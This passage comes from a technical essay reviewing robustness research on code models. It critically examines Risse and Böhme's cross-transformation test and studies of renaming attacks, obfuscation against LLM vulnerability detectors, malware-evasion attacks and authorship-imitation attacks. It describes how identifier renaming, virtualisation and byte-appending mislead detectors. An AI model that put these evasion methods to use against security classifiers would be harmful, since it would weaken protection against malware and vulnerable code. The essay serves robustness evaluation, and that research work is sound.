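| Against $L_\infty$, strength 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Against $L_\infty$, strength 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| Against $L_\infty$, strength 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Against $L_2$, strength 2,400 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| Against both, strengths 16 and 4,800 | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Raising the strength from 4 to 16 increased the known score by 17 points and lowered the unforeseen score by almost 5, so anyone who looked only at the known attack would have picked the worse model. Adding a second attack to the training barely helped and took twice as much computation as $L_2$ training alone. Training did carry over to some extent, since every model trained against an attack did far better on the unforeseen ones than the ordinary model.

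For code, the analogue of dividing by $\text{ATA}$ is to compare $S(A, t)$ with $S(\{t\}, t)$, the score of a model trained on the test transformation itself. This helps distinguish a transformation that is hard because it is new from one that is hard even for a model trained on it. The strengths are harder to carry over to code. A pixel can change by 4 or by 16, but there is no obvious scale on which renaming a variable is a smaller change than reordering a statement.

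The definition is also hard to apply once an attack has been published. The fog and snow attacks were unforeseen in 2019, but anyone can now read the paper and download them. Kang and colleagues ask others not to train on the six attacks, but a designer who complies can still build a defense with them in mind. Published code transformations have the same problem.

### Early tests with two renaming methods

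According to Risse and Böhme, several early studies of code models trained and tested on different rewrites, but the two were always of a similar type, usually identifier renaming.

One example uses MHM and a later method called ALERT, from *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (2022). As Risse and Böhme describe it, the researchers trained on names from their own method and tested on names from MHM, and robustness improved. The two methods differ in several respects:

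- MHM draws new names at random from a vocabulary and may rename functions as well as variables. ALERT renames only local variables and uses pre-trained models to suggest names that suit the context.
- MHM picks the variable to change at random. ALERT starts with the variable that contributes most to the right answer, and falls back on a genetic algorithm, which mixes and mutates sets of names, if its greedy search fails.

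Four programmers rated how natural the new names looked on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave MHM's an average of 1.86 and ALERT's close to 4. The search method also affects how often an attack succeeds. When MHM had to choose from the same natural names as ALERT, it fooled a CodeBERT vulnerability detector on 35.7% of the programs the detector had classified correctly, compared with 53.6% for ALERT.

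Still, a model can pass this test by relying less on names. That helps if attackers rename things, but the test doesn't show whether the model can handle moved statements, dead code or new control flow. The test is also easier when the model is trained on the stronger renaming method and tested on the weaker one. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that models trained on random words and models trained on gradient-chosen words did about equally well against random words, but those trained on gradient-chosen words did better against gradient-chosen ones.

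Adding more renaming methods would not change this much. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a literature review, describes a third method, RNNS, which takes its names from real code. It reports that RNNS fooled CodeBERT and two similar models more often than MHM or ALERT while changing the programs less. An evaluator who trains on two of the three methods and tests on the remaining one has a harder test, but it still covers only renaming.

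### What a pre-trained model may have met already

So far, $A$ has been a list that the researcher controls. But most current code classifiers start from a pre-trained language model, and the pre-training data may include billions of lines of public code. Much of this code has been rewritten in some way. Websites serve JavaScript with variable names shortened to a letter or two, security researchers post obfuscated malware, and students submit thousands of versions of the same exercise. A transformation can therefore be common in the pre-training data even if it is absent from the fine-tuning data.

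A model may have been trained on the transformation, applied to other programs, or on the test program in its original form. *CODEMORPH* (Rao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) looked at the second kind of exposure using StarCoder, an open model whose training data is public. It applied 26 transformations separately to one Python and one Go program from that data, and StarCoder completed the resulting 52 programs correctly 94.3% of the time. A single rewrite may leave so much of a program intact that a model can still complete it from memory, in which case a high score is not evidence of robustness.

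Two programs are too few to settle much. In Rao and colleagues' main experiments, which applied several transformations to each program, completion accuracy fell by 24.67% on average across five languages. They treat this as a sign that the rewrites reduced the effect of leaked data, but the rewrites may also have made the programs harder to complete. Applying the same rewrites to programs published after the model's training data was collected could separate the two effects. If accuracy falls by 10 points on those programs and by 25 on the older ones, memorization is a good explanation for the other 15.

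What, then, can "unknown" mean for a pre-trained model? There are at least three answers.

The strictest approach is to design new transformations after the model was trained, but even a new transformation can produce ordinary code. Seven of the 26 transformations in *CODEMORPH* were new in the sense that none of five earlier papers listed them. They include adding exception handling and moving the condition of an `if` statement into its own function. Programmers have been doing both for decades, so a model has certainly seen code that looks like the result. If the output is unlike anything a person would write, a model's failure on it may be weak evidence about how the model handles real code.

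A more modest answer is to *disclose only the fine-tuning data* and claim only that a transformation was unknown during fine-tuning. Anyone with the fine-tuning set can verify this claim. It also fits the comparison between $S(A, t)$ and $S(\varnothing, t)$, where $\varnothing$ now means fine-tuning on unmodified programs. Both models start from the same pre-training, so the difference measures the effect of fine-tuning on $A$, but not how either model would do on a kind of rewrite it had never seen in pre-training or fine-tuning.

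The remaining option is a *contamination check*, which searches the pre-training data for traces of the transformation. Some tools make this easy by leaving distinctive names. When Tigress split one function, for example, the result had a name ending in `_ff_j2k_dwt_init_split_1`, a pattern that few people would type. Renaming leaves no such trace. Finding nothing in an open corpus is useful evidence that the transformation is unknown, but the makers of the strongest models don't publish their training data, so this check usually can't be run on them.

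I think the claim about fine-tuning should be the default, because it is the only one that can normally be verified. The name and date of the pre-trained model should appear beside it. The other two claims can strengthen it, and how much they matter depends on the purpose. A company that expects shortened JavaScript names has no reason to mind that its detector learned about them in pre-training, unless it uses the resulting score to predict performance on obfuscators that nobody has written yet.

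### Obfuscated code and language models

*A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*, by Li, Li and colleagues (2025), shows how hard such results are to interpret. The researchers collected 19 obfuscation techniques. Some change the layout (names, comments, spacing), some the data flow (splitting a variable, disguising a constant) and some the control flow. They tested 15 prompted models on vulnerable files in Solidity (a language for blockchain programs), C, C++ and Python. A model succeeded if it named the right type of vulnerability, even if it also listed wrong ones.

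The most damaging technique was virtualisation, which replaces a program with instructions for a made-up machine and an interpreter that runs them. On C and C++, it hid up to about 80% of the vulnerabilities that models had found before. Mixing in a second programming language hid up to about 75%.

Many rewrites *improved* detection. Li, Li and colleagues call it an upgrade when a model misses a vulnerability in the original and finds it after obfuscation, and a downgrade when the reverse happens. Upgrades made up 6.4% to 8.1% of all cases, depending on the language, and downgrades 7.5% to 10.7%, so the overall detection rate hardly moved. But the models had missed most of the vulnerabilities outside Solidity to begin with, which left far more room for upgrades than for downgrades. Dividing by the number of cases in which each was possible gives a different picture:

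| Language | Found in the original | Of those, lost after obfuscation | Of those missed, found after obfuscation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solidity | 58% | 18% | 19% |
| C++ | 19% | 48% | 8% |
| C | 15% | 58% | 8% |
| Python | 17% | 44% | 8% |

In three of the four languages, obfuscation cost the models around half of their correct detections.

Li, Li and colleagues suggest that upgrades happen because obfuscation removes misleading surface cues. This may partly explain them, but almost any change to the input will also tip some borderline answers each way. The models may also have reported more vulnerabilities. All the files were vulnerable, so a model that lists more weaknesses is more likely to include the right one and isn't penalized for the others. When the researchers gave credit for reporting any vulnerability, renaming raised one 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on C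 from 39% to 80%. The test included no safe files, so the results don't show how much of this increase came from better detection.

The study also reports a boundary at 8 billion parameters, with smaller models much more prone to downgrades and little further benefit from size above it. I don't think the evidence supports a boundary. The only models known to be smaller were two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and the two at 8 billion were both Llama models, so the effect of size can't be separated from that of model family. The study also reports nearly the opposite in one of its summary findings, where models with 8 billion parameters or more had *higher* downgrade probabilities. The choice of denominator may explain this, since a model that finds more vulnerabilities in the original code has more detections that can be downgraded.

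The study cannot compare scores on known and unknown transformations, because nobody trained the models on any of the 19 techniques. Its pattern of results could be explained by pre-training data that contained a lot of code with meaningless names and very little virtualised C, or equally well by virtualised C being hard to follow. GPT-4o did all the rewriting and was also one of the 15 models tested, so at least one model was tested on obfuscated code in its own style. GPT-4o may also have accidentally removed some of the flaws during rewriting.

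## Training on one transformation and testing on another

Most early studies that trained and tested on different rewrites used two different renaming methods. Risse and Böhme asked whether training on renamed programs also helps when the test programs contain other changes, such as dead code or reordered parameters. They trained vulnerability detectors on one transformation at a time and tested each detector on all the others. Training on a transformation restored most of the accuracy lost to that transformation but, on average, none of the accuracy lost to the others.

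### Algorithm 1

The procedure, which Risse and Böhme presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024 as "Algorithm 1", needs a training set, a test set, a score and $N$ transformations. It has four steps:

1. Train a model on the unmodified training programs and score it on the unmodified test programs. This score, $S_0$, is the baseline for everything else.
2. Apply each transformation $t_k$ to the whole test set, and score the same model on the result.
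3. Apply $t_k$ to the whole training set, train a new model on it, and score that model on test programs rewritten by $t_k$.
4. Score the new model on test programs rewritten by each of the other transformations.

In the notation introduced earlier, $S(\{t_k\}, t)$ is the score on $t$ after training on $t_k$ alone, and $\varnothing$ stands for ordinary training. The algorithm outputs three average changes from the baseline:

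$$D_{\text{none}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(\varnothing, t_k) - S_0\big], \qquad D_{\text{same}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k}\big[S(\{t_k\}, t_k) - S_0\big],$$

$$D_{\text{diff}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k}\sum_{j \neq k}\big[S(\{t_k\}, t_j) - S_0\big].$$

The scores form a grid with a row for each training transformation and a column for each test transformation. $D_{\text{same}}$ is the average of the diagonal cells, $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the average of the off-diagonal cells, and $D_{\text{none}}$ is the average of an extra row for the model with ordinary training. Every transformation counts equally in all three averages, so the known transformations can't be easier than the unknown ones, as they can be in a single split.

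Step 3 replaces the original training programs with their transformed versions instead of training on both. For the comment rule, for example, the model trains on 21,000 functions that all have an extra comment.

Risse and Böhme conclude that a model overfits to the training rewrites if $D_{\text{same}}$ is much better than $D_{\text{diff}}$. This rule omits $D_{\text{none}}$, which matters just as much. Suppose rewrites lower a detector's score by 10 points after ordinary training, 1 point after training on the same rewrite and 5 points after training on a different one. Under the rule, this would count as overfitting, even though training on rewrites had halved the drop on unseen transformations.

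### Transformations, models and datasets

Risse and Böhme grouped their eleven transformations by type:

| Family | Transformations |
| --- | --- |
| Renaming | Give all parameters random names; rename the function |
| Reordering | Reorder the parameters; move the function's code into a separate function |
| Insertion | Add code that never runs; add a comment; add white space; add a new function and a call to it; paste code from the training set into a comment |
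| Removal | Delete all comments |
| Mixed | Apply one of the ten rules above to each function, chosen at random |

The six models are the ones from the patch test. Five ranked between first and twelfth on the public leaderboard for Devign, part of the CodeXGLUE benchmark collection. Risse and Böhme added GraphCodeBERT because it is closely related to CodeBERT but also uses data flow in pre-training. The models differ mainly in their pre-training, which used between 2.3 million (VulBERTa) and 680 million (PLBART) pieces of code. VulBERTa also has its own tokeniser, with predefined tokens for C keywords and common library calls.

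The two datasets are Devign, with about 2,700 test samples, and VulDeePecker, with about 16,000. VulDeePecker's samples come from two US government collections and mostly concern buffer errors and poor management of resources such as memory.

With eleven transformations, each combination of model and dataset requires twelve trained models and 133 scores. All the experiments in the paper, including the patch test, take about 60 days on one A100 GPU.

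### Results

The table gives the average change from the baseline, in percentage points of accuracy for Devign and points of F1 for VulDeePecker. "None", "same" and "different" refer to the rewrites used in training.

| Model | Devign: none | Same | Different | VulDeePecker: none | Same | Different |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UniXcoder | −4.3 | −1.1 | −5.0 | −2.8 | −1.2 | −5.4 |
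| CoTexT | −2.2 | −1.4 | −3.0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | −1.5 | −0.6 | −2.1 | −9.3 | −0.6 | −9.1 |
| CodeBERT | −3.4 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −4.5 | −0.7 | −8.2 |
| VulBERTa | −1.7 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −8.2 | −0.9 | −7.3 |
| PLBART | −2.1 | −0.7 | −2.6 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.5 |
| **Published mean** | **−2.5** | **−0.7** | **−3.2** | **−4.3** | **−0.8** | **−5.9** |

On both datasets, all six models did better on the transformation they had trained on than on the others. The gap averaged 2.5 points of accuracy on Devign, or about 68 of the 2,700 test functions, and 5.1 points of F1 on VulDeePecker. An evaluator who tested CodeBERT on Devign with only the training rewrites would conclude that training had completely removed the accuracy loss caused by rewriting, but the model still lost an average of 4 points on the other rewrites.

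The averages include some transformations that have little effect on Devign, such as changing white space, renaming and deleting comments. Depending on the model, reordering the parameters lowered scores by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and pasting training code into a comment lowered them by 2.1 to 11.5. Moving the code into a separate function substantially lowered only CodeBERT's score, and adding a simple comment hurt UniXcoder far more than the other models.

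This matters for $D_{\text{diff}}$ because a harmless transformation leaves no lost performance to recover, so training on something else can only do harm. Averaging could then hide a real benefit on the damaging transformations. However, Risse and Böhme also plotted the damage from each transformation after training on the others, and they describe the pattern as very similar to the one after ordinary training, which makes a large hidden benefit unlikely.

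The test is also easier than the word "different" suggests, because some of the paired transformations overlap. Of the 110 pairs of training and test transformations, 20 involve the mixed rule, which applies each of the ten other rules to about a tenth of the training functions. Two other pairs match the plain comment rule with the rule that pastes code into a comment. If anything, these pairs should have made the benefit of training seem to transfer better, yet the average still shows no gain.

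### Training on a mixture

Few people would train a detector on a single kind of rewrite, so Risse and Böhme ran a leave-one-out variant on Devign. They held out one of the ten basic rules, applied a random one of the other nine to each training function, and tested on the held-out rule.

After training on the mixture, all six models were more accurate on the held-out rule than after training on a single different rule, but less accurate than after training on the held-out rule itself. Risse and Böhme show these results only as box plots, so the amount of accuracy recovered is hard to state precisely.

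They had expected this result because their set contains groups of similar rules. For example, when the plain comment is the held-out rule, about one training function in nine still has code pasted into a comment. But variety itself may also help, since a model trained on code in nine different forms is less likely to depend on any one of them.

Holding out whole families of rules would help separate these explanations. For instance, training could leave out the five insertion rules and use only renaming, reordering and comment removal. If accuracy on dead code still improved, resemblance between the rules would be a poor explanation. Either way, the mixture shows that data augmentation doesn't always fail as single-rule training did. The ZigZag result from Li, Tang and colleagues also supports this, since training on three transformations at once improved results on five others.

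### "77.5% stronger"

Risse and Böhme report that training on a different rewrite made the loss 30.2% larger on Devign and 77.5% larger on VulDeePecker than ordinary training did. These are relative increases in small losses.

Each percentage is an average of six ratios, one per model. CoTexT's loss on VulDeePecker grew from 0.6 to 2.0 points, an increase of 233%. CodeBERT's grew by many more points, from 4.5 to 8.2, but that is an increase of only 82%. The models that had lost least to begin with therefore affect the average most. The mean loss itself grew from 4.3 to 5.9 points of F1, an increase of 1.6 points, or about 37%. On the same dataset, the mean loss of accuracy grew from 0.7 to 1.0 points, a difference of about 50 of 16,000 samples.

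Two of the six models did slightly better on VulDeePecker after training on a different rewrite. GraphCodeBERT's loss shrank by 0.2 points and VulBERTa's by 0.9.

The 77.5% also doesn't match the final table, whose six rows give about 91%. Using the CoTexT and VulBERTa values from the first version of the study, *Limits of Machine Learning* (2023), which tested only three models, gives exactly 77.5%. The headline figure was probably not updated when those two results changed. The published mean of −4.3 may also be out of date, since the six rows average −4.5. With −4.5, the extra loss is about 1.5 points instead of 1.6.

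The first version shows even more clearly how averaging ratios can mislead. It reports a loss "97.4% stronger" on VulDeePecker, where the mean loss rose only from 3.0 to 3.7 points.

### Is the extra loss real?

On Devign, the extra loss from training on a different rewrite is 0.7 points, or about 19 of 2,700 functions. Suppose two models give different predictions for 300 of these functions. By the paired formula given earlier, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so a single comparison could easily produce a 0.7-point difference by chance.

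The published figure is more reliable than that, because it averages many comparisons and all six models moved in the same direction, by between 0.5 and 0.8 points. If each direction were equally likely, six models would agree only about one time in 32. But all six were scored on the same test, so their results are not independent, and each model's result depends on a single ordinary training run. If that run happened to turn out well, every model trained on a rewrite would look worse by comparison.

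Comparing the two versions of the study gives a rough idea of how much such results can vary. When trained on one transformation and tested on another, VulBERTa lost 5.7 points on VulDeePecker in the 2023 version and 7.3 in the 2024 version. The 1.6-point difference is as large as the average effect on this dataset. A new training run or a change in the set-up could explain it.

Another problem is the choice of epoch (one pass through the training data). Risse and Böhme trained each model for ten epochs, measured its accuracy on the test set after each, and used the highest value. A model's score can therefore come from its third epoch on unmodified programs and its eighth on programs with reordered parameters, but a user has to choose one version without knowing how programs will be rewritten. The published scores also suggest that different metrics come from different epochs. On unmodified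 Devign functions, CodeBERT's precision of 84.7% and recall of 57.2% would imply an F1 of about 68%, but the reported F1 is 59.6%.

Picking the best epoch inflates every score. If accuracy varied independently between epochs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten would be about 1.5 points above the average. The inflation cancels out of a comparison only if accuracy varies equally in all the conditions. If it varies more on rewritten programs, the study understates how much rewriting lowers accuracy. Choosing the epoch on a validation set would have avoided the problem, and the Devign split includes one.

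A model trained only on rewritten functions may also be a little worse at everything, including unmodified code. The change for a single cell of the grid has two parts:

$$S(\{t_k\}, t_j) - S_0 = \underbrace{\big[S(\{t_k\}, \text{clean}) - S_0\big]}_{\text{cost of training on } t_k} + \underbrace{\big[S(\{t_k\}, t_j) - S(\{t_k\}, \text{clean})\big]}_{\text{damage done by } t_j}$$

Here "clean" means the unmodified test programs, and $D_{\text{diff}}$ is the sum of the two parts. The plot of individual transformations above isolates the damage by comparing each model with its own score on unmodified code. If the damage was about the same as after ordinary training, the extra 0.7 points would mostly be lost accuracy on unmodified code. Training on one rewrite would then have made the detectors slightly less accurate in general but no more fragile. Keeping the original functions in the training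 set might prevent this loss of accuracy, but the experiment didn't try it.

Some of the loss may also come from a change in how readily the models flag code as vulnerable. On Devign, training on a different rewrite raised recall by an average of 2.3 points and the false-alarm rate by 5.3. A new threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Risse and Böhme's results don't show whether it would, because all six metrics they report depend on the threshold.

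### In what sense the models overfit

Risse and Böhme conclude that the models overfit to features that the training rewrites introduce and that are unrelated to the label. Most of the rewrite rules apply to vulnerable and safe functions alike, so for those rules "overfit" can't mean that a model uses the rewrite as a clue to the label, the way it might use a comment containing the word "FLAW".

A model can adapt to code in one particular form. If all parameters have random names in training, their names stop being useful, and the model has to rely on something else, such as the order of the parameters or the words in the comments. Reordering the parameters then still hurts its performance. A model trained on functions with an added comment can learn to ignore that comment without becoming any less dependent on names. This interpretation explains why training on the same rewrite used in testing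 works so well, without assuming that training on a different one does harm.

Training on one transformation helps with that transformation but, on average, not with others. On both datasets, the gap between matched and mismatched transformations is several times larger than the disputed extra loss from mismatched training, and it has the same sign in all twelve comparisons. None of the objections about ratios, epochs or small samples comes close to explaining this gap. It is much less certain whether training on a mismatched transformation makes results worse or just fails to improve them.

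The data also limit the conclusion, because a detector can score well on this kind of data from word counts alone, as Risse and colleagues showed. A detector that had learned to trace how a buffer gets its length might apply that skill across different rewrites. Training on Devign does little to encourage this, so the experiment mostly shows how rewriting affects surface clues.

### Adversarial training and later work

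The 2023 version includes a test that the 2024 paper dropped. After ordinary training, Risse and Böhme trained the three models further with a method from 2020 that inserts a variable declaration optimised to mislead the model. They then tested the models on the eleven ordinary transformations. Compared with ordinary training, average accuracy changed by +0.2 points for VulBERTa, −1.4 for CoTexT and 0.0 for PLBART. Training on misleading declarations evidently didn't prepare the models for other kinds of change. As *Limits of Machine Learning* acknowledges, this was only one method of adversarial training, and it too used only one kind of rewrite.

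Risse and Böhme intended Algorithm 1 for checking new defences. They mention a training method that discourages detectors from relying on variable and library names and seems to work against simple changes such as renaming. Its developers had not tested it on transformations outside its training, a comparison that step 4 provides.

Later studies of augmentation often test something other than robustness to an unknown transformation. *Enhancing Pre-Trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection via Semantic-Preserving Data Augmentation* (2024) enlarges a training set with many natural-looking rewrites, because public datasets contain few vulnerable functions, and reports higher accuracy and F1 on Big-Vul. More varied training data can raise these scores whether or not the detector becomes robust to a transformation it hasn't seen. *Learning Generalizable Multimodal Representations for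 Software Vulnerability Detection* (2026), by contrast, cites earlier studies in which refactoring brought limited and inconsistent gains. It favours small changes such as swapping two statements at random, even though a swap may alter what the program does.

The six models in the main experiment are old and small by current standards. They date from 2020 to 2022, and the largest, CoTexT, has 222 million parameters. A larger model's broader pre-training data may already include most of the eleven rewrites, which could shrink both the initial loss and the gap.

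*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) runs a related test on newer models, using detectors based on Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek. It applies seven semantics-preserving transformations, including random parameter names and added comments, to the test programs only. This corresponds to step 2 of Algorithm 1, so it can measure how much the rewrites reduce the detectors' performance. Testing whether training on one transformation protects them against another would also require steps 3 and 4, with a separate fine-tuning run for each transformation.

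## When robustness carries over to unseen transformations

Risse and Böhme found that training on one rewrite brought, on average, no benefit against others. Studies of other tasks and attacks have found results from a substantial benefit to a large loss. To compare them, it helps to ask how much of the benefit carries over. With $S(A,t)$ as before, the share that carries over to a transformation $t$ outside the training set $A$ is

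$$\tau(A,t) = \frac{S(A,t) - S(\varnothing,t)}{S(\{t\},t) - S(\varnothing,t)}.$$

The numerator is the gain on $t$ from training on something else, and the denominator is the gain on $t$ from training on $t$. A value of 1 means the other training worked just as well, 0 means it had no effect on $t$, and a negative value means it made performance on $t$ worse. Risse and Böhme's averages on Devign give a ratio of about −0.4. The ratio is unreliable when the denominator is small.

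Transfer could depend on how similar the training and test rewrites are, how strong the training rewrites are, whether they were found by search, and how varied they are. Most experiments change several of these factors at once, so the useful comparisons are the few that change only one.

### Attacks with overlapping methods

The most complete cross-test comes from malware detection. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) trained MalConv, an older network that takes the raw bytes of a Windows program as input. They used three published attacks that leave the program's behaviour unchanged. One replaces instructions in place with equivalent ones, one moves blocks of instructions to another part of the file, and one appends bytes at the end.

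Each training batch was half original programs and half attacked versions. Lucas and colleagues then ran all three attacks from scratch on each new model, using 100 malicious programs from the test set. An attack succeeded if it pushed the model's score for a program below the threshold that gives false alarms on 0.1% of benign programs. They recalculated this threshold for each model so that a model could not look robust just by flagging more programs as malicious.

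| Training | Success of displacement attack | Success of in-place attack | Success of appending attack | Unmodified malware caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 90% | 26% | 84% | 96% |
| On displacement | 14% | 15% | 65% | 95% |
| On in-place changes | 81% | 10% | 83% | 95% |
| On appending | 66% | 16% | 30% | 90% |
| On all three | 14% | 13% | 21% | 91% |

The rows for displacement and in-place training are averages over several settings. In the best settings, training on an attack cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 5% for displacement, from 26% to 6% for in-place changes, and from 84% to 30% for appending.

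Robustness transferred partially and unevenly. Displacement training gave roughly 70% of the possible benefit against in-place changes, but in-place training gave only about 12% against displacement. Training on either displacement or appending gave about a third of the possible benefit against the other. In-place training gave almost no benefit against appending.

The similarity between the attacks explains this pattern fairly well. Displacement makes code changes similar to those of the in-place attack and, like appending, adds bytes chosen to mislead the model. The in-place attack adds no bytes, so training on it doesn't expose the model to such additions. Lucas and colleagues found the same general trends for in-place and displacement training on a second network, AvastNet.

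They report that training reduced the success rate of an attack left out of it by up to 65% in relative terms. In their averaged results, the largest relative reduction is 50%, where displacement training lowered the in-place attack's success rate from 26% to 13%. That is a drop of only 13 percentage points because the in-place attack was already weak.

### The same technique from another tool

Two rewrites with the same name and basic idea can still give a model quite different inputs. Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025), in *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, tested this with two obfuscators, tools that make programs harder to analyse. Tigress rewrites C source code, while O-LLVM changes the program during compilation. Uhm and colleagues trained one version of the binary similarity model BinShot on the output of each tool and tested both versions on both tools.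 Each test pair contained an obfuscated function and an ordinary one, and the model had to predict whether they came from the same source, as half the pairs did.

| Trained on | Tested on | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| O-LLVM | O-LLVM | 0.995–0.998 | 0.845–0.922 | 0.914–0.958 |
| O-LLVM | Tigress | 0.980–1.000 | 0.180–0.212 | 0.304–0.349 |
| Tigress | Tigress | 0.986–0.990 | 0.752–0.780 | 0.854–0.871 |
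| Tigress | O-LLVM | 0.747–0.891 | 0.248–0.445 | 0.372–0.593 |

The ranges cover four O-LLVM techniques (one of them a combination of the other three) and five Tigress techniques. On the unfamiliar tool, the O-LLVM model missed about four in five matching pairs but raised almost no false alarms. A lower threshold might therefore recover many of the matches. The area under the ROC curve would normally help settle this, but in all 18 tests the published value equals the accuracy to three decimal places. This happens when the area is calculated from yes-or-no answers on balanced data, so these values give no information about other thresholds.

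The Tigress model's recall fell, and its false-alarm rate, calculated from precision and recall, rose from about 1% to between 5% and 8%. A shift in scores alone can't explain both changes. Uhm and colleagues conclude that this model adapted better than the O-LLVM model, and its mean F1 on the unfamiliar tool was higher, at 0.46 against 0.33. But mean accuracy differed little, at 63% against 60%, because accuracy also counts correctly rejected non-matching pairs, which F1 ignores.

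The O-LLVM and Tigress datasets differed in size and compiler as well as obfuscator. The O-LLVM data contained 684,690 functions from 11 software packages, and the Tigress data contained 59,088 functions from one. Uhm and colleagues compiled the O-LLVM programs with Clang and the Tigress programs with GCC. Testing the O-LLVM model on *unobfuscated* GCC code would have shown how much of the loss came from the compiler. They built such a test set but used it only for the Tigress model. They also generated each obfuscated program only once, although both tools make random choices.

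Some evidence suggests that Tigress code was not the main obstacle. The original BinShot, trained without obfuscated code, did about as well on it as the version trained on Tigress. It therefore did far better than the O-LLVM version. But the original was also trained on 15 packages and used a different encoder, so this doesn't prove that O-LLVM training caused the poor result. Training on code from a single compiler could have caused it instead.

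One comparison avoids most of these problems. Three of the five Tigress techniques have a counterpart in O-LLVM: disguised arithmetic, branches that never run, and flattening, which turns a function into a loop around a large `switch` statement. The other two, virtualisation and disguised jumps, have none. If training on a technique helped with another tool's version of it, the O-LLVM-trained model should have done better on the first three, but its mean F1 was 0.33 on both groups. The Tigress-trained model scored about the same on all five, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to have hidden a benefit. However, the change of compiler may have lowered scores enough to hide one.

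Tools can implement the same technique differently. In their arithmetic rules, for example, O-LLVM often inserts random constants, whereas Tigress relies more on logical operators. If an evaluator trains on one tool's flattening and holds out another's, the test may therefore be harder than one would expect from the shared name.

### Two attacks on authorship

A small cross-test in authorship attribution keeps the programs and compiler the same. In *RoPGen*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) attacked DL-CAIS, a neural network that identifies a program's author, on C++ programs by 204 programming contestants. One attack searches for up to three transformations that make the classifier name the wrong author. The other imitates another author's style without querying the classifier, using 23 features such as naming habits and the choice between `for` and `while`.

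| Training | Success of searched small changes | Success of style imitation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 87.7% | 94.8% |
| On searched small changes | 61.4% | 100.0% |
| On style imitation | 80.6% | 15.8% |
| On both, with the full RoPGen method | 58.3% | 15.0% |

These figures count any wrong author as a success. Training on small changes gave no protection against imitation. Training on imitation may have helped a little against small changes, but the test covered at most 160 programs, so the 7-point fall could easily be due to chance.

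Li, Chen and colleagues describe their defence as effective against "known and new attacks". The "new" attack is the imitation attack, which they introduced themselves. Their method trains on both kinds of rewrite, and it uses the attack's own procedure to make training programs that imitate other authors. The average reductions they report are therefore results on known transformations (22.8 percentage points for attacks aimed at a particular wrong author and 41.0 for attacks that succeed with any wrong author).

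The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of resemblance between the attacks, because they differ in several ways. Imitation can change many features of a program at once, while the other attack changes little but uses the classifier's outputs to choose its changes. Either difference could keep robustness to one attack from carrying over to the other.

### Old examples make transfer look easy

A cross-test can also overstate transfer if it reuses old rewrites. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, introduced GraphCodeAttack, which looks for code structures that go with particular predictions and inserts them into a program as code that never runs. They retrained CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT either on these insertions or on examples from one of two renaming attacks, ALERT, which picks natural names, and CARROT, which picks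 random ones. They tested every retrained model on the examples from all three attacks. The table gives the accuracies on the GraphCodeAttack examples.

| Task and model | Trained on random names | Trained on natural names | Trained on insertions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | 59.6% | 57.9% | 60.5% |
| Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT | 57.8% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Clones, CodeBERT | 92.3% | 93.4% | 96.7% |
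| Clones, GraphCodeBERT | 92.3% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Authorship, CodeBERT | 29.2% | 60.7% | 76.6% |
| Authorship, GraphCodeBERT | 1.0% | 2.7% | 41.4% |

For vulnerabilities and clones, training on name changes appears to work almost as well against insertions as training on insertions. But Nguyen and colleagues made these examples to fool the original models and did not attack the retrained ones. Since the original models get every example wrong, almost any retraining will improve the score. Both tasks have only two labels, so a retrained model that changes its answer is automatically right. Authorship has 66 possible answers, and a changed answer can easily still be wrong, which may be why only authorship shows a gap between known and unknown transformations.

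A useful control would be to fine-tune the model again on unmodified programs with a different random seed and test it on the same examples. If the new model also got about 58% of the vulnerability examples right, the apparent transfer would be just variation between training runs. Repeating the attacks on the retrained models, as Lucas and colleagues did for malware, would be even better.

### Random examples and searched examples

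The malware study does isolate the effect of searching for misleading changes. Lucas and colleagues trained one model on random displacement changes and another on displacement changes chosen to mislead the current model. Producing the chosen changes took at most 20% longer than producing the random ones. Training on random changes lowered the displacement attack's success rate from 90% to 78%, while training on chosen changes lowered it to 13%. For appending, training on random bytes lowered the success rate from 84% to 79%, and training on chosen bytes lowered it to 30%. Training on random in-place changes had no effect.

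With 100 test programs, the 12-point fall from random displacement may be a real benefit, but the 5-point fall for appending is hard to distinguish from chance. Random displacement did little against the other two attacks. The in-place attack's success rate rose from 26% to 28%, and the appending attack's fell from 84% to 80%.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues split the search for a rewrite into two steps, choosing a rule and choosing words to fill any blanks in it. They used eight rewrite rules and models that predict a method's name. Ordinary data augmentation makes both choices at random. An intermediate method also uses random words but picks the rule that raises the model's loss the most. Full adversarial training picks the rule the same way but uses the gradient to choose the words. The table averages results over their four datasets, and the attack is the one-step adversary with gradient-chosen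 words.

| Network and training | F1 on unmodified code | F1 under attack | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens, ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 13.6 |
| Tokens, augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 10.2 |
| Tokens, worst rule and random words | 39.1 | 30.2 | 8.9 |
| Tokens, worst rule and chosen words | 39.1 | 33.5 | 5.6 |
| Tree paths, ordinary | 39.4 | 22.2 | 17.2 |
| Tree paths, augmentation | 39.6 | 22.1 | 17.5 |
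| Tree paths, worst rule and random words | 40.0 | 25.2 | 14.8 |
| Tree paths, worst rule and chosen words | 40.4 | 28.1 | 12.3 |

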